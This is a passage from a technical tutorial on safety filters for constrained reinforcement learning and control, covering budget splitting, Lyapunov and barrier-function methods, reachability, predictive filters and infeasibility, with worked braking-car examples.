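The filter has to check an action before the car executes it, so it compares the threshold with an estimated cost $\hat c_t$. This estimate may be too low by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, for instance if the filter uses the wrong friction value. How far the run can then exceed the total budget depends on whether the filter subtracts the estimated or the actual cost from the budget after each step.

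If the filter subtracts each step's estimated cost from the remaining budget, the estimated costs add up to at most $d$ and the real costs to at most $d + T\varepsilon$. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the real total can reach 11. If every step has an estimated cost of 0.1 and a real cost of 0.11, for example, the filter records a total of 10 when the real total is 11.

If the car can measure the cost after each step and the filter subtracts it from the remaining budget, errors no longer accumulate unnoticed. An action can pass the check at the last step only if the remaining budget is at least zero, and the cost of that step can exceed its threshold by at most $\varepsilon$. The total is therefore at most $d + \varepsilon$, or 10.01.

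Under an equal split, however, each overrun lowers the later thresholds. Let $n = T - t$ steps remain and let the real cost be $\tau_t + \varepsilon$. The remaining budget falls from $n\tau_t$ to $(n-1)\tau_t - \varepsilon$, and the filter divides it among $n-1$ steps:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{n-1}.$$

An overrun early in the run hardly matters, because many steps share it. Near the end, few steps remain to absorb one. If every step overruns by $\varepsilon$, the last threshold is

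$$\tau_{T-1} = \frac{d}{T} - \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{T-1}\right).$$

For $T = 100$ the sum in brackets is about 5.18. The last threshold falls to 0.048 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and to about −0.004 if $\varepsilon = 0.02$. No action has a negative estimated cost, so the safe action set is then empty:

| Cost that the filter subtracts | Error per step | Last threshold | Largest total cost |
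|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 0.01 | 0.100 | 11 |
| Estimated | 0.02 | 0.100 | 12 |
| Realised | 0.01 | 0.048 | 10.01 |
| Realised | 0.02 | −0.004 | No guarantee, because no action passes |

The last threshold stays nonnegative if the error is at most about 0.019. For a run ten times as long with ten times the budget, the maximum error is about 0.013, so it shrinks slowly as runs get longer.

A designer who knows $\varepsilon$ can add it to every estimate and test whether $\hat c_t + \varepsilon \le \tau_t$. The real cost then stays within the threshold and the original proof applies. At the first step of the example, the filter would allow an estimated cost of 0.09 instead of 0.1. The designer could also start with a budget of 9 and subtract estimated costs, which gives the same limit at the first step and also keeps the real total within 10.

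McMahan and Zhu deliberately introduce an error of this kind. Their exact method distinguishes every total that the car could have reached, and it took about a minute on a test problem with 15 steps. Rounding each cost down to a multiple of a unit $\ell$ reduces the number of totals, and the approximate method handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds. The real total can then exceed the budget by at most $T\ell$, and lowering the budget by the same amount compensates for this. They warn that a slightly smaller budget can greatly reduce the reward. For example, if a trip has an unavoidable cost of 9.5, a budget of 10 is enough, but no policy can complete the trip with a budget of 9.

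### The Lyapunov method: allowances relative to a baseline policy

An equal split fails when a cost is unavoidable because it sets the same limit for easy and difficult situations. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit how much worse than a known policy the new one may be in each state. In control engineering, a Lyapunov function is a quantity like energy that never rises as the system runs. Here it is an upper limit on the expected cost of the rest of the run. The method has five steps:

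1. Choose a baseline policy $\pi_B$ whose expected total cost is within the budget $d$. It may be slow or timid. The policy that minimises cost is one candidate.
2. Calculate the baseline's expected total cost from the starting state, $D_B(s_0)$, and its expected run length, $\mathbb{E}[T_B]$.
3. Divide the unused part of the budget by the expected length to get an allowance per step:
$$\eta = \frac{d - D_B(s_0)}{\mathbb{E}[T_B]}.$$
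4. For each state $s$, let $L(s)$ be the baseline's expected remaining cost from $s$ plus $\eta$ times its expected number of remaining steps. At the end of the run, $L$ is zero.
5. In each state, allow only those action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ that satisfy
$$c(s) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s') \le L(s).$$

The inequality in step 5 is the local rule, which requires the current cost plus the average value of $L$ at the next step to be at most the current value of $L$. The cost is written $c(s)$ because it depends only on the state in Chow and colleagues' setting.

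Suppose the budget is 10 and the baseline has an expected cost of 4 and an expected length of 60 steps. The allowance is $(10-4)/60 = 0.1$ per step, and $L(s_0) = 4 + 60 \times 0.1 = 10$. The allowance equals the equal split's first threshold, but here it limits how much the new policy may raise the expected value of $L$ at the next step compared with the baseline in the same state, whatever that state costs. A lorry that costs 3 units doesn't rule out every action, because the baseline incurs that cost too and $L$ already includes it, and the baseline's own choice always satisfies the local rule.

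To see why the rule limits the total, take the average of the inequality over all runs:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(s_t)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}[L(s_{t+1})].$$

When these inequalities are added up over the run, every intermediate value of $L$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big] \le L(s_0) \le d.$$

This resembles the budget proof with $L(s_t)$ in place of $B_t$, but it controls only the average. $L$ depends only on the state, so a car that has used much of its budget through bad luck gets the same allowance as one in the same state that has used none.

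Chow and colleagues also consider unequal allowances. Their sum is largest when the entire unused budget goes to the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline reaches that state in one run out of ten, and only once in that run, the allowance there is $6/0.1 = 60$ units, six times the whole budget. The average over all runs still stays within the budget of 10.

The algorithm then uses the new policy as the next baseline and repeats the procedure. Every policy in the sequence provably keeps to the budget on average and performs at least as well as the one before. In tests with a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 625 squares with obstacles, the policies stayed within the budget and performed well at every density of obstacles. Methods that replaced the total budget with stricter limits, including limits on single steps, were also safe but hardly improved on the cautious starting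 policy.

The guarantee requires a feasible baseline and a model of the transition probabilities, which the designer needs to calculate $L$ and average it over the next state. For larger problems, Chow and colleagues use neural networks to estimate these quantities from experience, so the safety properties hold only to the extent that the estimates are accurate. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write that the main open problem for Lyapunov methods is whether the inequality remains valid when a network approximates $L$ or conditions differ from those in training.

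### Estimating past costs from the current state

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, take account of past costs without recording them. A normal value function estimates the cost still to come from a state. Their backward value function estimates the cost that the policy has typically incurred by the time it reaches that state. The local rule adds the two:

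$$V_{\text{past}}(s) + Q_{\text{future}}(s,a) - c(s) \le d.$$

$Q_{\text{future}}(s,a)$ is the expected cost from now on if the car takes action $a$. The rule subtracts the current cost $c(s)$ because both estimates include it. For a policy that picks actions at random, the rule uses the average of $Q_{\text{future}}$. The designer can learn both functions from the same ordinary runs with standard methods, without a model of the dynamics.

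Because $V_{\text{past}}$ is an average, the rule can let some runs exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, and half of all runs reach a certain state with an accumulated cost of 2 and the other half with 8. The backward value is 5 (leaving out the current cost), so the rule allows an expected future cost of 5. The totals are then 7 and 13, so half the runs exceed the budget.

Satija and colleagues prove that every policy in training keeps to the budget on average, under two conditions. The process must be ergodic, which implies that the policy can eventually get from any state to any other. A single trip from A to B doesn't satisfy this unless each trip leads to a new start. The policy must also change slowly. If the current policy has an expected cost of 4, a step can cost up to 3 units and a run has 100 steps, their formula limits each change to

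$$\frac{10-4}{2 \cdot 3 \cdot 100^2} = 0.0001.$$

In any state, an update can therefore shift at most 0.01 percentage points of probability from some actions to others.

For continuous actions such as braking, the method also approximates the expected future cost as a straight-line function of the action near the proposed one, which gives a simple formula for the closest action that passes the check. Suppose the proposed action's expected cost exceeds the limit by 0.2 units, and each additional 1 m/s² of braking reduces that cost by 0.1 units. The formula then adds 2 m/s² of braking. If harder braking has diminishing returns, the real reduction is less than 0.2 units and the corrected action still exceeds the limit.

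### Including the remaining budget in the state

A car can easily track how much of its budget it has used, and several methods give the policy the remaining budget as an input. Castellano and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a state that has two actions. One earns a unit of reward and causes a unit of damage, and the other ends the run. With a damage budget of 5, the best policy takes the rewarding action five times and then stops. Without the remaining budget as an input, a policy has to treat every visit to the state alike, so its only safe choice is to stop at once.

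*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) shows that when outcomes are random, a filter that knows the exact remaining budget can still be left without a safe action if it compares that budget with an expected future cost. Suppose 5 units remain and an action costs 1, after which the least possible future cost is either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The expected total is $1 + 4 = 5$, so the filter allows the action. But half the time, 4 units will remain and the least possible future cost will be 7.

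Their solution is to adjust the budget after each random outcome. Ignoring discounting, the new budget is

$$\delta_{t+1} = V^*(s_{t+1}) + \delta_t - Q^*(s_t,a_t),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the lowest expected future cost from state $s$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost after taking action $a$ there. In the example, $\delta_t$ and $Q^*$ are both 5, so the new budget is 1 after good luck and 7 after bad luck. It always covers the expected cost of the best available action, and the safe action set is never empty. In return, the unlucky run costs 8 units instead of 5. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the average total stays within the original budget, not that each total does. The worst-case rule would have rejected the action, because $1 + 7 > 5$.

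Policies trained on recorded data for 38 simulated tasks had average costs of 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. The theorem assumes the true cost functions, but these policies used estimates.

#### Penalties for exceeding the budget

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aim for a guarantee on every run. They add the remaining budget to the state and give the policy an infinite penalty at every step after the budget has run out. Any chance of exceeding the budget makes the expected penalty infinite, so a policy with a finite expected penalty stays within the budget with probability 1. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the learning algorithm finds the optimal one.

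Learning algorithms can't handle infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one. An optimal policy may then accept a small risk of exceeding the budget. With a penalty of 200, a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it at the last step adds an expected penalty of about 0.2, so the policy benefits from taking the risk if doing so improves the rest of its objective by more than 0.2. In their experiments, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs. Penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased that number again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

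On a simulated pendulum, every test run stayed within the budget, and Sootla and colleagues describe the policies as safe with probability 1. They tested policies on 100 runs, and a policy that fails in nearly 3% of runs has a 5% chance of passing all 100. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training. It trains a policy but doesn't check its actions in operation, so a designer who needs a hard limit still has to add a filter.

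One practical advantage is that the budget can change without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with random starting budgets between 5 and 100, and the same policy then kept to budgets of 40 and 80.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, penalise only the amount by which a run exceeds its budget. In a simulated driving task, a limit on average cost kept the mean slightly below the budget, but individual runs often exceeded it and some cost more than twice the budget. When the constraint counted only the excess, the expected excess was almost zero and the reward fell only slightly.

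A small expected excess makes large overruns rare. If the expected excess is 0.1 units, at most 1% of runs can exceed the budget by 10 units or more, because 1% of runs exceeding it by 10 units would already account for the full 0.1. Small overruns can still be common, since every run could exceed the budget by 0.1 units. Moghimi and Ávila Pires enforce the constraint through training rather than a check at each step, so the expected excess for a particular policy comes from test runs.

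#### Tasks without a fixed end

A delivery robot that works around the clock has no last step, so its designer can't divide the budget by the number of remaining steps but can limit the average cost per step. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the accumulated violation of this limit to the state. Their penalty grows with that total, but only by a limited amount per step, whereas Sootla and colleagues use an infinite penalty.

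They prove that, with high probability, the accumulated violation after $T$ steps of learning is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the constant is 1, the bound on the total grows from 100 units after 10,000 steps to 1,000 units after a million, while the bound on the average violation per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that some policy satisfies the limit by a known margin. The result supports a claim about the robot's long-run average, but not that the robot will never use more than a fixed total amount.

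## Showing that a safe action will exist at every step

A filter can protect the machine only while at least one action passes its check. In many guarantees, the assumption that such an action will always exist is the hardest to justify, because it must hold in every state the machine will reach, and the filter helps determine which states those are. Drives recorded without the filter are poor evidence for this assumption, since a car with the filter ends up in different situations.

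A safety filter can itself steer the system into a region where no provably safe input exists. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) reports simulations in which this happened from several starting points, even though the filter picked a provably safe input whenever there was one.

### Viable states and invariant sets

The filter has to keep the car in viable states, those from which it can still stay safe for the rest of the run. Let $x$ be the car's gap to the obstacle, $v$ its speed and $b$ the hardest braking the road allows, and assume for now that the filter knows all three. The viable states are those with

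$$x \ge \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which gives the familiar 40 m at 20 m/s and 5 m/s². Strictly, some closer states are also viable near the end of a run, because the run ends before the collision. Designers usually ignore these and ask for safety without a time limit.

Checking viability directly would mean searching every possible future. A control invariant set reduces the check to a single step. A set $S$ of states is control invariant if, from every state in $S$, some available action is certain to keep the next state in $S$. The set of states with a positive gap doesn't have this property, because from 1 m away at 20 m/s, every action ends in a collision.

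The set defined by the braking distance does have it. If the car brakes at $b$ for one step of length $\Delta$, its new speed and gap are

$$v' = v - b\Delta, \qquad x' = x - v\Delta + \tfrac12 b\Delta^2,$$

and substituting these gives

$$x' - \frac{v'^2}{2b} = x - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, so a car whose margin starts at zero or more can always keep it there.

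Safety for the whole run follows by induction from four conditions:

1. Every state in $S$ satisfies the safety constraint.
2. The run starts in $S$.
3. $S$ is control invariant.
4. The filter executes only actions that are certain to keep the next state in $S$.

The first state is in $S$ by condition 2. If the state at step $t$ is in $S$, then at least one action passes the check by condition 3, and the state at step $t+1$ is also in $S$ by condition 4. Therefore, every state of the run is in $S$ and satisfies the constraint, and the safe action set is never empty, a property called recursive feasibility.

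Condition 3 replaces an assumption about the whole future with a property of a set, and the designer can check before the run whether the set has that property. The rule that reserves enough budget for the worst case works the same way, with the remaining budget as part of the state.

Any control invariant set works, but a larger one gives the policy more freedom. For example, the states in which the car is parked short of the obstacle form an invariant set, but a filter that used it would never let the car move. The largest invariant set consists of all states that are viable without a time limit. Shrinking a set for extra caution can leave it no longer invariant. If the designer keeps only the viable states with a speed of at least 10 m/s, a car at 10 m/s and 10 m from the obstacle has to brake, which takes it out of the set.

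### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Reachability analysis, which Xiong and colleagues use, calculates the viable set by working backwards from the unsafe states. The states it never excludes form the largest safe set.

For the car at 20 m/s, the first pass excludes gaps below 1.975 m, the distance the car covers in one step of full braking. The second pass raises the minimum gap to 3.9 m. After 40 passes it reaches 40 m, and further passes change nothing at that speed. The rule from the first example, which looked only one step ahead, corresponds roughly to stopping after the first pass.

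The designer must know the dynamics, the limits on the actions and the largest possible disturbances. The calculation then accounts for weak brakes and conflicting constraints automatically, and if disturbances are bounded, it can cover the worst case at every step. If the model is right and the run starts inside the computed set, the filter always has a safe action.

The usual method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, is limited by computing time. It calculates a value at every point of a grid over the states, so the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, while six variables need a trillion. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six state variables. Once the calculation is done,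 the filter itself needs little computation, since it only looks up stored values.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a safe set by a single number. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, and the filter accepts an action only if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

The margin $h$ may fall, but by no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of its current value. If the run starts with $h(s_0) \ge 0$, applying the inequality $t$ times gives

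$$h(s_t) \ge (1-\alpha)^t\, h(s_0) \ge 0,$$

so the state never leaves the set. Schoellig and colleagues give a more general form, in which the permitted fall can be any suitable increasing function of $h$.

For the car, $h = x - v^2/(2b)$ works. Holding a speed of 20 m/s lowers $h$ by 2 m per step, which the rule allows only while $\alpha h \ge 2$. The filter therefore intervenes when the gap falls below 42 m with $\alpha = 1$, 60 m with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 80 m with $\alpha = 0.05$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. When $h$ is 18 m and $\alpha = 0.1$, braking at about 0.5 m/s² is enough. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter doesn't intervene until the car has to brake almost as hard as it can.

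The proof requires every state in the set to have an available action that satisfies the inequality. A function that meets this requirement is a valid barrier function, but it is only a candidate until someone proves that it does. The car's $h$ is valid because full braking keeps $h$ constant.

Suppose the designer had used the gap itself, $h = x$, with $\alpha = 0.1$. At 20 m/s the filter would let the car hold its speed down to a gap of 20 m. At 18 m it would allow the car to travel only 1.8 m in the next step, which would take a deceleration of 40 m/s², eight times the brakes' maximum. The safe action set is therefore empty, and the car has been unable to stop in time since the gap fell below 40 m. According to *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns barrier functions from recorded data, the standard guarantees for barrier filters generally assume that actuators have no limits.

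Barrier functions need less computation than reachability analysis. The filter checks one inequality per step, and can often find the permitted action closest to the proposed one by solving a small optimisation problem. Valid barrier functions are hard to find, however, because no general method works for nonlinear systems. The functions designers find usually cover only part of the viable set.

#### Building the function from a known invariant set

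Wabersich and colleagues, who work at Bosch, remove this difficulty for linear systems. They start from a convex control invariant set $\Omega$ that contains the zero state, around which the controller regulates the machine. For each state $s$ they find the smallest factor $r(s)$ for which the scaled set $r\Omega$ contains $s$. The factor is 0 at the centre of the set and 1 at its edge, and the barrier function is

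$$h(s) = 1 - r(s).$$

This function is always valid. A state with factor $r$ is $r$ times some state in $\Omega$, from which an action $a$ leads back into $\Omega$. Because the dynamics are linear, the scaled action $ra$ takes the original state to a point in $r\Omega$, so the margin does not shrink. The action $ra$ is permitted as long as the set of permitted actions is convex and includes doing nothing.

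The remaining problem is therefore to find $\Omega$, and fast algorithms exist for this. For a chain of five inverted pendulums with ten state variables, Wabersich and colleagues took about a second to compute a set slightly smaller than the largest possible one, while a classical exact method for a related set had not finished after 24 hours. On a real electric motor, the filter took at most 28 of the 150 microseconds available in each control step. These guarantees require a linear model, convex constraints and an invariant set that the designer already has. For very fast hardware, Wabersich and colleagues also offer a neural network that approximates $h$, but the proof then shows only that the state approaches a neighbourhood of the safe set.

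### Predictive filters and the backup plan

A predictive filter checks each proposed action without needing a formula for the viable states. It looks for a plan that begins with that action and ends, within a fixed number of steps, in a terminal set. The terminal set is a small invariant set where safety is easy to prove, such as the states in which the car is parked short of the obstacle. Some filters use an optimiser to find the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one. Others, called model predictive shields, simulate one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, and check that it reaches the terminal set safely.

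Recursive feasibility comes from saving the plan. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* contains a proof by induction that works as follows:

1. At step $t$ the filter holds a safe plan that ends in the terminal set, and the machine executes its first action.
2. At step $t+1$ the rest of the plan is still safe. The filter adds one more action at the end, which keeps the machine in the terminal set.
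3. If the filter finds a new safe plan that begins with the policy's next proposal, it adopts that plan. Otherwise the machine executes the next action of the old one.

At 42 m and 20 m/s, for example, the car can hold its speed for one step and then brake fully for 40 steps, so the proposal passes. At 40 m the filter finds no plan that starts by holding speed, and the car carries out the braking it has already planned. A failed search therefore reduces performance somewhat, but the car stays safe even if the filter missed a better plan.

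The proof assumes that the filter has a safe plan at the start and that the model predicts the states correctly throughout. If disturbances push the machine off the predicted path, the old plan may no longer be safe, so the filter needs the tighter planning limits of robust model predictive control.

The plan must also cover the 40 steps the car needs to stop. With a horizon of 30 steps, the filter finds no plan that ends at a standstill, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away. Goodall and Belardinelli report that their shield's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, and that a short horizon makes the shield more conservative. They also found that extending the horizon beyond a certain length makes no significant difference.

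The three approaches differ mainly in when the designer has to do the difficult work:

| Method | What it needs besides a model and action limits | Main cost | Why no action might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Bounds on the disturbances | Calculation before the run, exponential in the number of state variables | The run starts outside the set, or the model is wrong |
| Barrier function | A function for which some action passes in every state | Finding the function and proving it valid | The function ignores an actuator limit or conflicts with another constraint |
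| Predictive filter | A terminal set and a safe plan at the start | Planning at every step | The horizon is too short, or a disturbance invalidates the old plan |

### Weak actuators and conflicting constraints

When the safe action set is empty, either the machine is already in a state from which no action can keep it safe, or the filter is stricter than safety requires. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) calls the first case intrinsic infeasibility and the second representational infeasibility. Adjusting the filter helps only in the second case. In one of the paper's braking examples, the filter ran out of permitted inputs, and doubling one of its tuning parameters restored them only for a while because even maximum braking could not keep the vehicle safe.

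The car with $h = x$ behaves in the same way. If the designer raises $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 when the set becomes empty at 18 m, the filter again lets the car hold its speed until the gap falls below 10 m. The problem then goes unnoticed for five more steps, while the car uses up distance in which it could have braked.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell the two cases apart before the run. Each barrier constraint sets a lower or an upper limit on the input, and so does the actuator. If they all limit the same input, a permitted value exists exactly when the highest lower limit is no greater than the lowest upper limit. For example, a car might have to brake at 4 m/s² or more because of an obstacle ahead, and at 3 m/s² or less because of a lorry close behind. The brakes can satisfy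 either constraint alone, but no action satisfies both.

With a linear model and linear constraints, these comparisons are linear inequalities in the state. A linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, can then check all the states in a region at once. Mousavi and colleagues prove that if the check succeeds for the filter's whole safe set, the filter has a permitted input at all later times.

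Their main example is a point that moves along a line with an acceleration between −2 and 2, subject to five constraints on its position and velocity. One constraint is that position plus velocity plus 1 must not be negative. At position 2 and velocity −2.8 this sum is 0.2, so the point is still safe, but the filter requires an acceleration of 2.6, which is above the limit. This requirement is stricter than necessary, since an acceleration of 2 would keep the sum at 0.04 or above. A different tuning of the filter would fix the problem.

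At position 1.8 and the same velocity, the sum is zero. The point needs an acceleration of 2.8 to keep the sum from falling below zero. Tuning can't change that figure, so the designer has to exclude the state. Mousavi and colleagues do so by limiting how fast the point may approach two of its position boundaries. The new set excludes both states, and their test certifies every state in it.

They also applied their filter to a simulated aircraft that had to stay within limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load using only two controls. The sideways load peaked at 0.00771 g, within its limit of 0.008 g, while a simpler filter that ignored this limit let it reach 0.00975 g. The proof covers only the linear model used in the design, and the simulated aircraft was nonlinear, so this result is experimental evidence and does not follow from the theorem.

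Other tests cover only the current moment. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) compares what the constraints require of a group of robots with what their actuators can supply, and gives a number that is negative exactly when no joint action is safe. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives a similar measure that allows for disturbances and whose size shows how much control authority is left. These numbers are useful warnings, but a positive value now doesn't imply a positive value later, as the multi-robot paper points out.

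### Uncertainty about the state

When a filter has only an estimate of the machine's state, it must find one action that is safe in every state the machine could be in. This is straightforward for the braking car because harder braking is safer whatever the exact gap and speed, so the filter can plan for the shortest possible gap and the highest possible speed.

In other systems the right action depends on where the machine is. Nanayakkara and colleagues give the example of a point on a line that must stay between −1 and 1 but drifts away from zero, moving faster the further out it is. At 1 it needs a push to the left, and at −1 it needs an equal push to the right. If the estimate is 0 and the error can be as large as 1, the point could be at either end, and no single push is safe at both. Under their barrier inequality, this conflict begins once the error can exceed about 0.58. No action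 is then safe when the estimate is in the middle of the safe region, where a designer would be least likely to look for a problem.

Their solution adds a second barrier function that keeps the system in a part of the safe set where a push in one known direction always helps. A safe input must exist for the second function too, which may require a third, and so on. They prove that the sequence ends for a wide class of systems, including those with a polynomial barrier function and an input whose effect is the same in every state. In the simulation where the ordinary filter had run out of safe inputs, the new filter kept the system out of both the unsafe region and the region without safe inputs.

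Nanayakkara and colleagues prove this for a single input and a known bound on the estimation error, assuming that the input has no limit. With the settings of their simulation, the input that their formula guarantees to be sufficient can be ten times the worst shortfall in the barrier inequality. A real motor may not be able to supply that input, in which case the designer would again have to show that a safe action exists.

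### When the constraint holds but other states run away

A filter can have a permitted action at every step, satisfy its constraint for the whole run and still ruin the system. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, studied the parts of the state that the barrier function leaves out. In their linear example the filter keeps the first of three state variables from becoming negative, while the third follows

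$$\dot x_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 + a x_3.$$

Without a filter, the controller brings all three variables to rest whether $a = -1$ or $a = 1$. With the filter, they still come to rest if $a = -1$. If $a = 1$, the first variable stays in its permitted range, as guaranteed, but the third grows without limit. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter in that case.

They found a milder version of this behaviour in a cart that balances a pole. A filter that kept the pole within 60° of vertical let the cart drift away along its track. A controller designed to stop the drift worked when the parameter that sets how fast the barrier function may decrease was 10, but not when it was 2. Their conditions for avoiding such behaviour assume unlimited inputs, as do the barrier functions they study.

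The induction proof still holds, but it covers only the constraint the designer wrote down. If the cart must stay on a track of finite length, the designer has to add its position to the safety constraint and find a new invariant set that respects both limits. The new set is smaller and may exclude some starting states that were acceptable before.

### Theorems that assume a safe action exists

Many published results leave the reader to show that a safe action will exist at every step. In *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) consider a machine with known dynamics that learns about random disturbances of unknown size while it operates. At every step, an optimiser looks for the input closest to the proposed one that keeps the next state safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each of their safety theorems assumes that this optimisation problem has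 a solution and concludes that the next state is safe with the stated probability.

The assumption is least plausible at the start, when the filter has little data. Their basic method keeps the planned state away from the boundary by the estimated standard deviation of the disturbance, in the direction of the boundary, multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{tn}{(t-n-1)\,\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $t$ the number of observations. For $n = 3$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the factor is about 39 after five observations and 18 after a hundred. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m, the machine must first stay 3.9 m from every boundary and later 1.8 m. In a corridor 5 m wide, no position satisfies the early requirement on both sides.

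When no solution exists, Farokhi and colleagues suggest raising $\delta$ until one does. Going from 0.01 to 0.04 halves the margin but quadruples the permitted risk at that step. The method does not steer the machine towards states where the original $\delta$ will be achievable again. To turn the theorem into a guarantee for the whole run, a designer would have to find a set of states in which the problem always has a solution, show that the machine stays in it, and combine the probabilities from the separate steps.

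*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) makes the more useful assumption that every state in the safe set has an input that satisfies the barrier inequality. It then proves safety for the whole run by the usual induction. Because the assumption is about a set rather than each moment of a future run, the designer can try to prove it in advance with one of the methods above. The filter also has a learned constraint that discourages actions that will require large corrections later. The filter can always relax this constraint, so the learned constraint never leaves the filter without a permitted input.

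### What remains of the guarantee when no action passes

If a filter finds no permitted action, it should first confirm that none exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) warns against confusing a machine that lacks the necessary control authority with a numerical solver that has failed to find an existing solution. If there is no permitted action, the filter can choose the action that violates the rule least, relax the rule or hand over to a fallback.

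For the car, the least-violating action is full braking. In the earlier example of a car 30 m from the obstacle, $h = 30 - 40 = -10$ m. Full braking keeps $h$ at that value until the impact, when the gap is zero and $v^2/(2b) = 10$ m, which gives the impact speed of 10 m/s found in that example. The filter can no longer guarantee that the car avoids a collision, but it still guarantees a limit on the impact speed, as long as it keeps braking and the value of $b$ is correct.

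A relaxed constraint lets the optimiser violate the rule by an amount $\varepsilon_t$, called slack, at a price. With slack the optimiser always finds an answer, but as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) observes, the answer may not be safe. If the slack never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the barrier inequality becomes

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t) - \varepsilon,$$

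and repeating it from a start with $h(s_0) \ge 0$ gives $h(s_t) \ge -\varepsilon/\alpha$ at every step. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ m and $\alpha = 0.1$, the car's margin never falls below −0.5 m, so any collision happens at no more than about 2.2 m/s. Without a proven limit on the slack, nothing of the guarantee remains.

The form of the penalty on slack also matters. Suppose the policy proposes no braking and the rule requires 4 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. An optimiser that minimises the squared change to the action plus 9 times the squared slack chooses 3.6 m/s², which breaks the rule unnecessarily. If the penalty is instead proportional to the slack, with a high enough coefficient (8 or more in this case), the optimiser chooses exactly 4 m/s². Schoellig and colleagues recommend such a term because, in convex problems, it confines violations to cases where the original rule has no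 solution. *V-OCBF* uses only a squared penalty. Its slack stayed close to zero in experiments, which is encouraging but does not prove that the slack will always stay small.

A fallback preserves the full guarantee if the current state belongs to a set that is invariant under the fallback. A predictive filter's saved plan meets this condition because the filter has already checked it. An emergency controller that takes over when the car can no longer stop in time does not meet it, however reliable the controller is, so the filter must hand over while the fallback can still succeed.

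The best fallback depends on the machine. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four responses for a robot that moves battery parts: stopping the commanded movement, retreating from the hazard, trying a fixed list of alternative movements, and calculating a permitted movement close to the original. Stopping is reasonable for a slow robot arm, but a car at 20 m/s cannot stop within one step.

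A designer can also prepare for small excursions by using two invariant sets, one inside the other. In the design of Wabersich and colleagues, the filter normally keeps the machine in the inner set. If the state is between the two, the filter gradually brings it back, and the real safety constraint still holds because the whole outer set satisfies it. The simulated chain of pendulums recovered from a start outside the inner set, which was 90% as large as the outer one in every direction. The drawback is that the policy has to stay within the smaller set during normal operation.

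## Accounting for errors in the estimated context

The proof that the braking car always has a safe action assumes that the road's maximum deceleration is known. A real filter has only an estimate, and a set that is invariant under the estimated value may not be invariant under the true one.

Suppose the filter assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s² when the road allows only 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, it calculates a stopping distance of 25 m, but the car actually needs 40 m. The filter therefore lets the car hold its speed at gaps of 30 m and 28 m. It orders full braking at 26 m, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 12 m/s.

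Every check was correct for a road that allows 8 m/s². The car's deceleration would have revealed the error, but only once the car started braking, which was 14 m too late. The opposite error is much less serious. If the filter assumes 5 m/s² and the road allows 8 m/s², the car starts braking 40 m from the obstacle and stops 15 m short of it.

### Replacing the estimate with a set of contexts

A designer can replace the assumption of an accurate estimate with a set $Z$ of possible contexts and two requirements:

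1. The true context $\kappa$ lies in $Z$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
2. The filter accepts an action only if it is safe for every context in $Z$.

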